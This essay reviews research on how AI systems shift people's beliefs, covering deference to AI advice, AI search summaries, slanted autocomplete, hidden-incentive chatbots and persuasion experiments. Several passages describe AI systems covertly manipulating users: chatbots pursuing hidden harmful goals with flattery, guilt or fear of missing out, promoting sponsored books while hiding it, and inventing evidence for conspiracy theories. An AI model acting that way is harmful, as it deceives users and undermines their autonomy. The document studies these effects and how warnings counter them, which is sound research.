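Money made people somewhat more careful. In Experiment 3 they asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions on average, down from 5.3, and in Experiment 4 their share of correct answers rose from 7% to 14%. They would still have done better to decline more often. Under the payment rule, the average person with AI in Experiment 4 would lose about 39 cents over the six questions, and the average person without it would lose about 4 cents. The stakes were small, and people might take more care over a larger decision, such as a mortgage.

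Marcoccia and colleagues tested only an unreliable AI. Participants had little way of telling that it was unreliable, so they would probably have treated a reliable one in much the same way, at least at first. The experiments therefore show that people may defer to an AI even on a kind of question it is bad at, but not that they defer too much in general.

This could matter for drift because public opinion includes undecided people. In the city arguing over a traffic charge, some residents have no idea whether such charges work. If they ask assistants that share a slant, many of them may end up on the same side, and the balance of opinion would shift without anyone abandoning a view they held. Film trivia can't establish that this happens, because people may be warier of advice about politics, and those who don't know about a policy may never ask.

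### How often people open the sources

Outside the laboratory, researchers can observe whether people open the pages behind an AI answer. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) used a month of browsing records that the Pew Research Center collected from 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18% of these adults' Google searches produced an AI summary, which Google calls an AI Overview.

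On search results pages with an AI summary, people clicked a source cited in the summary on only about 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to these pages, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They also stopped browsing more often, after 26% of visits to pages with a summary compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

These differences don't prove that the summaries caused people to click less. Google tends to show summaries for longer searches and for questions, some of which may need only a short answer. The differences remained after the researchers accounted for the wording of the search and each person's habits, but searches can differ in other ways. The researchers also had to repeat the searches in April to see which ones produced a summary, so they may have misclassified some visits.

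A randomised experiment gives firmer evidence. In early 2026, Agarwal and Sen recruited more than 1,000 people to install a browser extension that removed AI Overviews for a random part of the group. Over two weeks, when an Overview appeared, it reduced clicks on unpaid search results by 39.8% and increased searches without any click by 34.5%. People who saw Overviews didn't find searching measurably easier or the results better. When they clicked through to a website, they stayed no longer than people without Overviews, so there is no sign that their fewer visits were more careful.

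The effect extends to Wikipedia, which many people use to check facts. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) estimates that AI Overviews reduce visits to its English articles by about 15%.

However, people who don't click through to a source would not always have used it to check the answer. Before AI summaries, people often had to open a page to get any answer, and many believed the first page they opened. Someone who now reads a summary and leaves may be no more trusting than before. But an AI system has chosen and reworded the information in the summary, and readers can see what it changed or left out only if they open the source.

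In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) examined what a reader would find by checking Overviews against the pages they cite. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, they ran 55,393 trending searches from a US location and collected 7,583 Overviews. They had an AI model split the text into 98,020 claims and compare each with the pages its Overview cited. Two people checked a sample of 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98.

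The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. They contradicted 2.7%, conflicted on 1.4%, and did not address the remaining 7.0%. The average Overview contained about 13 claims, one or two of which lacked support, and there was about one contradicted claim for every three Overviews. An unsupported claim can still be true, and the researchers could not use some sources, such as social media posts or paywalled text.

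These figures partly excuse the people who don't click. Overviews match their references nearly nine times out of ten, so checking a claim at random would usually confirm the summary. But readers also lack an easy way to tell which claims to check. The websites that Overviews cited were on average more credible than the other results on the first page, scoring 0.73 compared with 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet Xu and colleagues found that the quality of the sources had little to do with whether they supported the claims. A reader who recognises a respected newspaper among the links therefore learns little about whether it supports the claim.

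The study covers trending searches. About half were about sport, and Google showed Overviews for only 7.5% of the political ones. The study tested whether claims in the Overviews matched their sources, but not whether the selection of claims was balanced.

### From an accepted answer to a belief

People can copy an AI's answer into a survey without believing it. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) describes what would have to happen for them to believe it. The paper defines belief offloading as using something outside yourself, whether on purpose or not, to form, maintain or revise a belief. This is a special case of cognitive offloading, or using the outside world to save mental effort, as when someone stores a phone number instead of memorising it. Unlike a stored number, which is only information, a belief also guides what a person does and how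 they reason about other things.

Their definition has three conditions:

- **Uptake:** the person comes to hold the belief at least partly because of what the AI system told them or how it framed the matter.
- **Formation:** the person then reasons from the belief or acts on it.
- **Integration:** the belief lasts, and continues to guide the person at other times and in other situations.

In an example from Guingrich and colleagues, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, and it suggests Waitrose, an upmarket British supermarket. The newcomer starts shopping there regularly and gradually comes to seem, even to themselves, like a "posh" person. Had they thought about what they wanted, they might have chosen the cheaper Aldi. If the chatbot had instead listed nearby shops with their prices and the newcomer had picked one, they would have handed over the research but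 still made the decision themselves. The researchers call this delegation.

The two are harder to separate than the example suggests, because whoever does the research can influence the conclusion. A chatbot that left Aldi off the list would have settled the matter while appearing to leave it open. The definition is also ambiguous, because Guingrich and colleagues first require all three conditions but later say that a case may already count once it meets the first two. The stricter version suits the study of drift better, since a belief that lasts only a few days can't add to a slow change in opinion.

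*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* is a conceptual paper with no experiment, but its conditions for belief offloading help show the limits of the evidence on acceptance. Studies by Shaw and Nave and by Marcoccia and colleagues both showed uptake, meaning that people gave answers they would not otherwise have given. When money depended on the answers, people also acted on them, though they risked only 10 cents. Neither team checked later whether participants still thought the ball cost 10 cents or remembered the turtle's colour. The paper's first condition also doesn't require people to know that they depend on the AI, since they may feel that they reached the conclusion themselves.

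## Influence that people do not notice

Influence can go unnoticed in three ways. Suppose a resident of the city with the proposed traffic charge reads slanted answers for a month and comes to favour the charge. The resident may think the answers were balanced. They may attribute their new opinion to something else, such as a walk along a busy road. Or they may believe that they have favoured the charge all along.

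People who complain that an assistant is biased may still feel sure it didn't affect them, and people who know their opinion has changed may be wrong about why. Failing to notice the change at all is the hardest of these mistakes to correct, because people don't look for the cause of a change they don't think happened.

### Autocomplete that takes sides

Much of the evidence comes from experiments with writing assistants that suggest how to continue a sentence. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) introduced this design in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences, in a mock Reddit discussion, on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, whenever they paused for three-quarters of a second, and could accept them word by word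 with the Tab key. Hidden instructions to the model steered its suggestions toward the view that social media is good for society in one group and bad in the other.

In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote without an assistant. The favourable assistant moved attitudes by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19.

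The researchers also asked participants separately about the assistant's slant and its influence on them. When the assistant contradicted a person's view, 30% noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, and about 20% said it had inspired or changed their thinking and argument. When it agreed with them, 10% noticed the imbalance and 34% reported an influence. The people whose views were contradicted thus noticed the slant more often but reported an influence less often. Their reports may be accurate, since they also accepted fewer suggestions.

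Several of the same researchers ran a larger test. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 people. The researchers preregistered both, meaning they filed their plans before collecting the data.

In the first experiment in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote unaided, and others received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all in favour of testing. Those who received suggestions ended up nearly half a point more favourable to testing, on a five-point scale, than those who did not. Answers on such scales often have a standard deviation (SD) of 1 to 1.5 points, which would make the shift roughly 0.3 to 0.5 SD.

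Another group read the AI's arguments as a fixed list and then wrote without an assistant. The list had a weaker effect than the suggestions, so the information in the suggestions can't explain the whole shift.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, with suggestions from GPT-4. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view," and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The researchers had recorded everyone's opinions weeks earlier, so they could compare each person's answer with their earlier one. People with the biased assistant moved towards its position, while the control group's opinions did not shift.

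Roughly three-quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News, and Dolan reports that most rejected the idea that it had influenced them. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reports that participants tended not to notice any change in their own thinking. But the question Dolan describes was about the assistant's influence, so a person could answer "no" because they thought their view had not changed, or because they knew it had and attributed the change to their own thinking.

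The researchers made these assistants far more one-sided than an ordinary product is likely to be. In the 2023 experiment, independent raters judged that 86% of the assistant's full-sentence suggestions supported the intended side. The size of the shift may therefore not carry over to everyday tools, but the lack of awareness is more likely to, since people who miss a strong slant would probably miss a weak one too. Neither team checked whether the new attitudes lasted.

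### Do people persuade themselves by writing?

Williams-Ceci and colleagues suspected that their participants had partly persuaded themselves. Older experiments had shown that people who write in support of a position tend to move towards it, and Williams-Ceci gave Dolan three possible explanations. In cognitive dissonance, people adjust their opinions to relieve the discomfort of having written something they don't believe. In self-perception, people infer their opinions from what they do, so someone who has just written three sentences against fracking concludes that they must be against it. In biased scanning, writing for one side brings its arguments to mind, and those arguments are still the easiest to recall when people answer the survey.

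The weaker effect of the fixed list supports some version of self-persuasion. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, also supports it. Its abstract reports that participants' essays moved towards the AI's position along with their survey answers. Jakesch and colleagues also argued that if good arguments had won people over, their posts should have moved gradually towards the assistant's side, but the posts differed from the first sentence onwards. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a writer who accepts a suggestion in the first sentence makes that sentence one-sided whether or not they believe it.

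About 30% of the people who saw suggestions in the first experiment accepted none, and Dolan reports that their attitudes shifted too. This is a problem for the theory that people persuade themselves by adopting the AI's words, because if they had to adopt the words, this group's attitudes should not have shifted. Williams-Ceci is less definite, saying that attitudes shifted "even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions", which could mean only that the average included them. If their attitudes didn't shift at all, the other 70% must have shifted by about 0.7 points to produce an overall average of half a point.

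If people who accepted none of the assistant's suggestions did move toward its position, their starting views are unlikely to explain it. In the 2023 experiment, people accepted fewer suggestions when they disagreed with the assistant. Those who accept none probably start further from its position than the average person, so comparing them with the control group would tend to hide a shift.

Self-persuasion could still occur if the assistant changes what people write about, even when they accept none of its suggestions. For example, someone about to write about victims' families might see a suggestion about the constitution and write their next sentence about that instead, in their own words. This fits biased scanning better than dissonance, because people who write only what they believe have no mismatch between their words and their beliefs to resolve.

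Repetition might also explain the result. People read the fixed list once, before they began, while suggestions kept appearing as they wrote. The two groups therefore differed in when and how often they saw the material, as well as in whether they had the chance to adopt the words. Researchers could separate these effects by showing the suggestions at every pause but disabling the Tab key.

Mor Naaman, the senior researcher on both papers, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before using AI. This habit makes sense under any of these explanations and gives him a record of what he thought beforehand.

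### Chatbots with a hidden incentive

Unlike an autocomplete tool, which supplies a sentence at a time, a chatbot can work toward a hidden goal through a whole conversation. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain discuss an everyday question, such as "Should I start investing?", with GPT-4o. Four of the six versions of the chatbot had a hidden incentive, harmful to the user in two and benign in two, and could use tactics such as flattery, guilt or fear of missing out. The other two versions gave balanced advice. For the question about investing, the researchers tracked the belief that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments.

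People's ratings of the relevant belief changed by about 16 points on a 0-to-100 scale, counting changes in either direction across all six versions, including the neutral ones. If one person goes from 50 to 66 and another from 50 to 34, each has changed by 16 points, but their average opinion is still 50.

The direction of the changes gives better evidence. A harmful incentive doubled the odds that a person moved towards the harmful belief. For example, if 25% of people would have moved that way anyway, doubling the odds raises the share to 40%. The researchers did not check whether the changes lasted.

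Before revealing the incentive, Shen and colleagues asked participants how manipulative the chatbot had been, but the paper does not report their answers. The experiment therefore shows that a concealed goal can affect beliefs, but it does not show that people failed to notice the goal. The team also ran automated manipulation detectors on the transcripts. Almost none of the scores were related to how far a person's belief had moved, so an auditor who reads conversations may find flattery without learning whether it changed anyone's beliefs.

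In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested awareness with a question that had a right answer. They had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to receive, and secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Of the people who used a search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those who used a chatbot instructed to promote them.

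Only 22% of the people who used that chatbot said they had noticed any bias. Of the books those people named as promoted, 80% really were sponsored. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intentions, the share of people who noticed bias fell to 15%, but the share who chose a sponsored book also fell, to 40.7%.

### Why some warnings work and others fail

In their second autocomplete experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others about it afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift in participants' attitudes.

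*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports a very different result, from two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Chatbots tried to change participants' views on housing or on one of 15 other political questions, such as the minimum wage. Beforehand, some participants read a few sentences saying that language models can have motives other than accuracy, that people can "prompt" them to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may emphasise one side. Reading this message reduced the change in attitudes by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). The pooled reduction was 2.1 points on a 0-to-100 scale. The message did not significantly reduce trust in AI.

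Experiments with other warnings help to explain the difference.

| Study | What people learned | Result without the warning | Result with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | The writing assistant is biased | Attitudes moved towards the AI | No reduction |
| Salvi and colleagues | The chatbot will promote some books, which carry a "Sponsored" label | 61.2% chose a sponsored book | 55.5% (not a significant difference) |
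| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* | The content is AI-generated | 12.6-point shift | 13.1-point shift |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The content is AI-generated, and the chatbot has instructions to persuade | 12.6-point shift | 6.3-point shift |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* | The chatbot is biased against the reader's party | 1.20-point shift on a 0-to-4 scale | 0.86-point shift |
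| Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* | Which replies use manipulative tactics, and why | 15.3-point shift | 3.3-point shift |

A warning's content clearly matters. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's label gave 1,500 British adults no new information, since at least 98% in every group realised they were talking to an AI. Persuasion fell by half only when the researchers also quoted the chatbot's instructions. But content can't be the whole explanation. Naaman says his team told people outright that the assistant was biased, and Salvi and colleagues told people which books the chatbot was promoting.

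A better explanation may be that warnings help people when they have a claim to argue against. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants reported more counterarguing when they knew the chatbot's purpose. DiGiuseppe and Robison compared transcripts from an experiment with 2,144 Americans and found that people who received the stronger of two party warnings wrote more and argued more. Someone finishing their own sentence or choosing a novel has no such claim to rebut. None of these teams tested the same warning in both kinds of setting, so this explanation remains a guess.

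Timing might also matter. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that warnings might need to appear alongside the biased suggestions. Smith and colleagues tested this in conversations like those of Shen and colleagues, with 488 people and a chatbot that always had a harmful goal. After the chatbot's third reply, half of the people saw a notice that it might be manipulative, and tags then marked each reply that used a manipulative tactic. That half moved 78% less towards the harmful belief than the other half.

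The chatbot reported its own tactics to Smith and colleagues' interface, an advantage that a real product would lack. When the team had another AI model identify the tactics from the text alone, its judgments hardly agreed with those of human readers. Orchinik and Rand's message also worked without any reminders during the conversation, so timing can't fully explain why the autocomplete warnings failed.

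With 1,097 people divided between several groups, Williams-Ceci and colleagues would probably have detected the effect of a warning that halved a half-point shift, but by chance they could easily have missed the effect of one that cut it by a fifth.

A warning that works can also make people resist accurate information. DiGiuseppe and Robison's chatbot corrected misconceptions about economics, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Their party warning reduced the correction by 28%, so people held on to the misconception more than they would have without the warning.

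Warning people that an AI makes mistakes can reduce the bias they pick up from it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which people diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue. An AI that made systematic mistakes helped with the first 60 pictures, and participants then judged 25 more alone. They picked up less of the AI's bias when told that it was wrong 20% of the time than when told that it was right 80% of the time. A general warning also helped, but people who received it still made more errors than people who had never had the AI's help.

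For unintended slant, a general warning may be the only kind available, since nobody knows which way the system leans. Encouragingly, Orchinik and Rand's general message worked about as well as one that also told people which side the chatbot would take. But both messages described deliberate persuasion, and a company whose system had picked up a slant by accident would have no instructions to persuade that it could disclose.

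### What people can report about their own minds

Researchers can tell when people miss a slant by comparing what people report with what the system did. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) found a noticeable gap even between the position an AI's answer took and the position participants thought it took. It is harder to establish whether people have missed an influence on their beliefs or a change in them, because their own accounts are a poor guide to either.

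Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) is the classic argument that people often can't observe the causes of their own behaviour, so they offer a cause that seems plausible. In one example, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked why, none of them mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Someone who thinks of autocomplete as a typing aid may likewise deny that it changed their mind, because they assume typing aids don't do that.

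People also misremember what they used to think. Bem and McConnell (1970) recorded students' opinions about how much control students should have over the courses on offer. A week later, they had the students write essays against their own views, then asked them to recall their earlier opinions. Students whose opinions had moved tended to recall an earlier opinion that matched the new one. In *Poor Metacognitive Awareness of Belief Change* (2018), Wolfe and Williams had people read a one-sided text on whether spanking is effective discipline. The readers' recollections of their earlier beliefs also leaned towards their current ones.

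In choice blindness experiments, researchers secretly alter a person's answer and see whether the person objects. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used a trick questionnaire to reverse the meaning of two of each participant's answers about moral issues. When participants reviewed their answers, 69% missed at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said minutes before. Strandberg and colleagues (2018) found that such false feedback could shift political attitudes for at least a week, and that the shift was larger when people had explained the altered answer. This supports the idea that people persuade themselves by arguing for a position, even one they didn't originally hold.

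The 2023 autocomplete experiment shows signs of the same memory problem. Jakesch and colleagues waited until after the task to ask participants what they had thought before it, because asking earlier might have made them feel bound by their answers. Random assignment should have made the groups' earlier opinions similar on average, but the assistants shifted recalled opinions by 0.14 SD, compared with about 0.2 SD for current ones. Some participants seem to have changed their view and revised their memory to match.

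People can misremember what they saw. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's control group, which saw no label, 29.5% recalled seeing one. Researchers who ask people whether AI has changed their views will therefore miss some changes and may record others that did not happen. This is one reason to measure opinions before exposure.

However, a denial does not by itself prove unconscious influence. Newell and Shanks argued in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014) that many experiments test awareness too crudely to support such claims. The shoppers, for instance, may have looked at the stockings from left to right and preferred the latest pair unless an earlier one seemed better. In that case, they were comparing quality, as they said, and were right that position was not their reason.

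A biased assistant can shift average opinion even when most of its users truthfully say that it had no effect on them. For example, if a quarter of users move by two points and the rest don't move at all, the average moves by half a point. Some users who were influenced may know that a suggestion gave them an idea but not think of that as influence, or may not want to admit it.

To show that influence went unnoticed, researchers need to find a shift in opinion among people who deny it. They can compare those people's opinions before and after exposure and check that the change is larger than the usual fluctuation in a control group. Williams-Ceci and colleagues' second experiment has the kind of data this requires, including opinions recorded weeks earlier.

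## How far one persuasive conversation moves opinion

Researchers who study overt persuasion also record people's opinions before and after exposure. Their experiments show how far an AI system told to persuade people can shift the opinions of those who give it their full attention.

### The standard experiment

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants first rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to talk to a chatbot instructed to argue for one side or to join a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The conversations could run from two to ten exchanges and took nine minutes on average. Participants then rated the statement again, and the effect of the conversation is the difference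 between the two groups' average final ratings. For one model, GPT-4o, the researchers collected ratings again a month later.

Other teams have the control group talk to an AI about something harmless, such as cats versus dogs in *Just the Facts* (2026). Any difference between the groups then comes from the argument rather than from chatting with an AI.

In a study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, conversations with 19 models on 707 issues moved opinion by 9.4 points on average, and by 15.2 points among people who had disagreed with the chatbot's position beforehand. Reading a 200-word message written by the AI had roughly 70% of the effect of a conversation. This is relevant to search summaries and other short AI-written texts, although the researchers had asked the AI for a persuasive message.

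### Adverts, debaters and elections

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with campaign advertising. Their first experiment, with 12,988 Americans, asked whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents, among other questions. Chatbots arguing for this raised the share of people in favour by 20.3 percentage points, while a video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. Part of the difference may be due to the time people spent, since the typical conversation had seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot.

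A change in the share of supporters can look larger than a change in average opinion, because someone who moves slightly, from undecided to in favour, counts as a whole new supporter. In Kalla's *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), one overt conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question.

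In a second experiment, with 6,157 people, Chen and colleagues had four chatbots argue against each participant's view on tuition fees or a $15 minimum wage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect, at 18.7 percentage points, and Grok 4 the smallest, at 11.8. All four moved opponents of these policies towards support more than they moved supporters towards opposition. The chatbots may argue better for the liberal side, or the opponents who joined the study may have been easier to persuade.

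AI also did better than skilled human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited elite debaters, including four world champions, and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, 4.6 points less than the AI systems, and the canvassers moved it by 6.9 points, 5.9 points less than the AI systems.

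Conversations with AI can also shift voters' preferences between candidates. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that brief conversations moved potential voters in all three countries towards the candidate they liked less.

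### Beliefs in conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories are a harder test because believers have a reputation for resisting counterevidence. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 believers discussed their theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which reduced their belief by about 20%. In the AI Trials Observatory (November 2026), Tappin and colleagues pool nine trials on conspiracy beliefs and find an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations.

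Effects measured in standard deviations (SD) depend on whom the researchers recruit. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports a fall of 7.5 points, or 0.37 SD, in belief in conspiracy theories about the September 2025 assassination of the American activist Charlie Kirk. In another experiment, belief fell by 12.1 points, or 1.06 SD. That experiment admitted only people who rated their belief between 25 and 75, so their ratings had an SD of only about 11 points, compared with about 20 in the Kirk study. With the Kirk study's spread, the same fall would have been 0.6 SD.

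*Just the Facts* raises another doubt about these numbers. In the original design, participants described their theory and their evidence, then rated an AI-written restatement of both. Someone who lowered their rating might still have believed the theory and conceded only that their evidence was wrong. The Kirk study suggests that this is not the whole explanation, because its participants also rated a fixed statement that there was a cover-up or conspiracy, and their agreement with it fell by about the same number of points.

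### Many claims, some of them false

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues varied chatbots' models, training and instructions to find out what makes them persuasive. Models trained with ten times as much computing power were only 1.6 points more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the person, which many people worry about, added 0.4 points on average. Chatbots simply told to persuade moved opinion by 8.3 points, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Across the rhetorical strategies tested, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points.

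When models made more claims, a larger share of them were false. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims may have been a by-product of the persuasion rather than its cause. Telling a Llama model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

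Later experiments only partly support the idea that providing information makes an AI more persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues limited an AI to the message length and writing speed of human debaters. Its claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. Because the limit changed length and speed as well as the number of claims, any of these could explain the result. Chen and colleagues used the same instruction to provide information and found no overall benefit. The instruction seemed to help Claude and Grok, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0.

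If the number of claims does affect how persuasive a conversation is, unintended slant could persuade people without sounding like persuasion. Ordinary chatbot answers are often long and factual, and an answer whose facts mostly favour one side could have some of the effect of an argument.

### How much of the change lasts

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that 36–42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, about a third of the effect on voters lasted more than a month. The 2024 study of conspiracy believers still found an effect after two months.

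The longest follow-up comes from the experiments with debaters and canvassers, whose participants rated the policies again five to ten months later (median ten). Among the 2,782 people who returned, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), so between 3% and a quarter of the original effect could have lasted. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero.

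Together, these results suggest that most of the change fades early and a small part lasts much longer. If the effect shrank by 60% every month, almost nothing would be left after ten months. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and issues.

The part of the effect that lasts also helps answer the common objection that participants just tell researchers what they seem to want to hear. People might do this a minute after the conversation, but ten months later they would be less likely to remember which answer the researchers seemed to want.

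It is less clear whether a conversation affects what people believe about later events. Costello, Rabb and colleagues had also studied the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. When a second would-be assassin appeared two months later, people whom the chatbot had talked out of theories about the first attempt had about half the odds of others of thinking that the truth about the second would stay hidden from most people. After the Kirk study, the researchers asked 872 participants about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan. This time the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on beliefs about the shooting, although it slightly lowered belief in conspiracies in general.

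### From opinions to actions

A persuasive conversation can also lead people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask British adults to sign real petitions on issues such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a chat about a neutral topic. In the second experiment, support for the petitions rose by only 0.15 standard deviations.

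The versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes most were not the ones that won the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second, but with so few versions, the true relationship could still be fairly strong. More convincingly, instructions to give information about the issue were among the best for changing attitudes but the worst for winning signatures. Attitudes also changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

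A chatbot can therefore change what people do by prompting those who already agree with it. Researchers looking for drift in beliefs could be misled if they counted signatures or donations instead of asking people what they believe. A rise in donations may not even show a lasting willingness to give. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had AI and canvassers raise money for Save the Children, the AI raised far larger donations on the day, but neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate about four and a half months later.

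### Whether truth has an advantage

If false arguments persuaded less than true ones, AI errors would tend to do less harm than accurate answers do good. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot argued for or against it. Another AI model fact-checked the theories and classed 91% as false.

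The table shows the average change in belief on a 0-to-100 scale. In every experiment except the third, the chatbot was allowed to invent evidence.

| Experiment | Chatbot | After arguments for the theory | After arguments against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o with nearly all safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| 2 | Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| 3 | Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
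| 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| 4 | Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first two experiments, arguments for and against a theory moved people about equally far on average, but arguments against more often produced a large change of mind. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard arguments against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments in favour.

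Participants had little sense of when a chatbot was misleading them. In the first experiment, they rated chatbots arguing for and against a theory as about equally unbiased, and their trust in AI rose slightly more after arguments for it. Similarly, in the political conversations Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues studied, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether people thought it had lied (a correlation of 0.05).

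Corrections worked well. After hearing arguments for a theory, participants learned that the chatbot might have used false information, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. But the correction came immediately, and the second chatbot had the full transcript. It would be hard to list the errors behind a slant that someone had picked up from hundreds of answers over several years.

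The instruction to use only accurate claims also helped. The share of clearly false claims made in favour of the theories fell from 22.8% in the second experiment to 5.9% in the third. In 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to argue for a theory, the chatbot did not do so, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Even without that instruction, GPT-5.2, the other model in the fourth experiment, argued against the theory in most of the conversations where it was told to promote it, and belief fell by 14.0 points.

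Belief in the theories still rose by 4.6 points in the third experiment, so accuracy did not remove the effect completely. Even in the most accurate quarter of conversations promoting a theory, belief rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. A chatbot can raise belief with accurate claims by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context, which checking each claim separately would not reveal.

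Truth did have an advantage in what people were willing to repeat. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. After arguments against a theory, the share who would publicly support it fell by 23.9 percentage points. After arguments in favour, it rose by less than 9 points with Claude, Gemini or Grok, and none of these rises was statistically significant. People may hesitate to repeat a doubtful theory in public even after coming to find it more plausible, so their posts could understate how far their beliefs have moved.

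### From paid conversations to everyday use

These results all describe what happens once a persuasive conversation takes place. The researchers chose the kind of topic, paid people to take part and gave the chatbot its side of the argument. Conversations with the AI persuaders and their human rivals typically lasted 14 minutes, and few people would choose to spend that long debating policy with a chatbot. Kalla argues that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies because a chatbot can't force its users into such a debate.

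The number of people who have the conversation therefore matters as much as how much it moves each person. Suppose one in twenty residents of the city arguing over a traffic charge has a conversation as persuasive as those in the ten-month study, and every chatbot takes the same side. The city's average opinion would move by about 0.6 points at first (12.9 ÷ 20), and about 0.1 points of that shift would remain ten months later.

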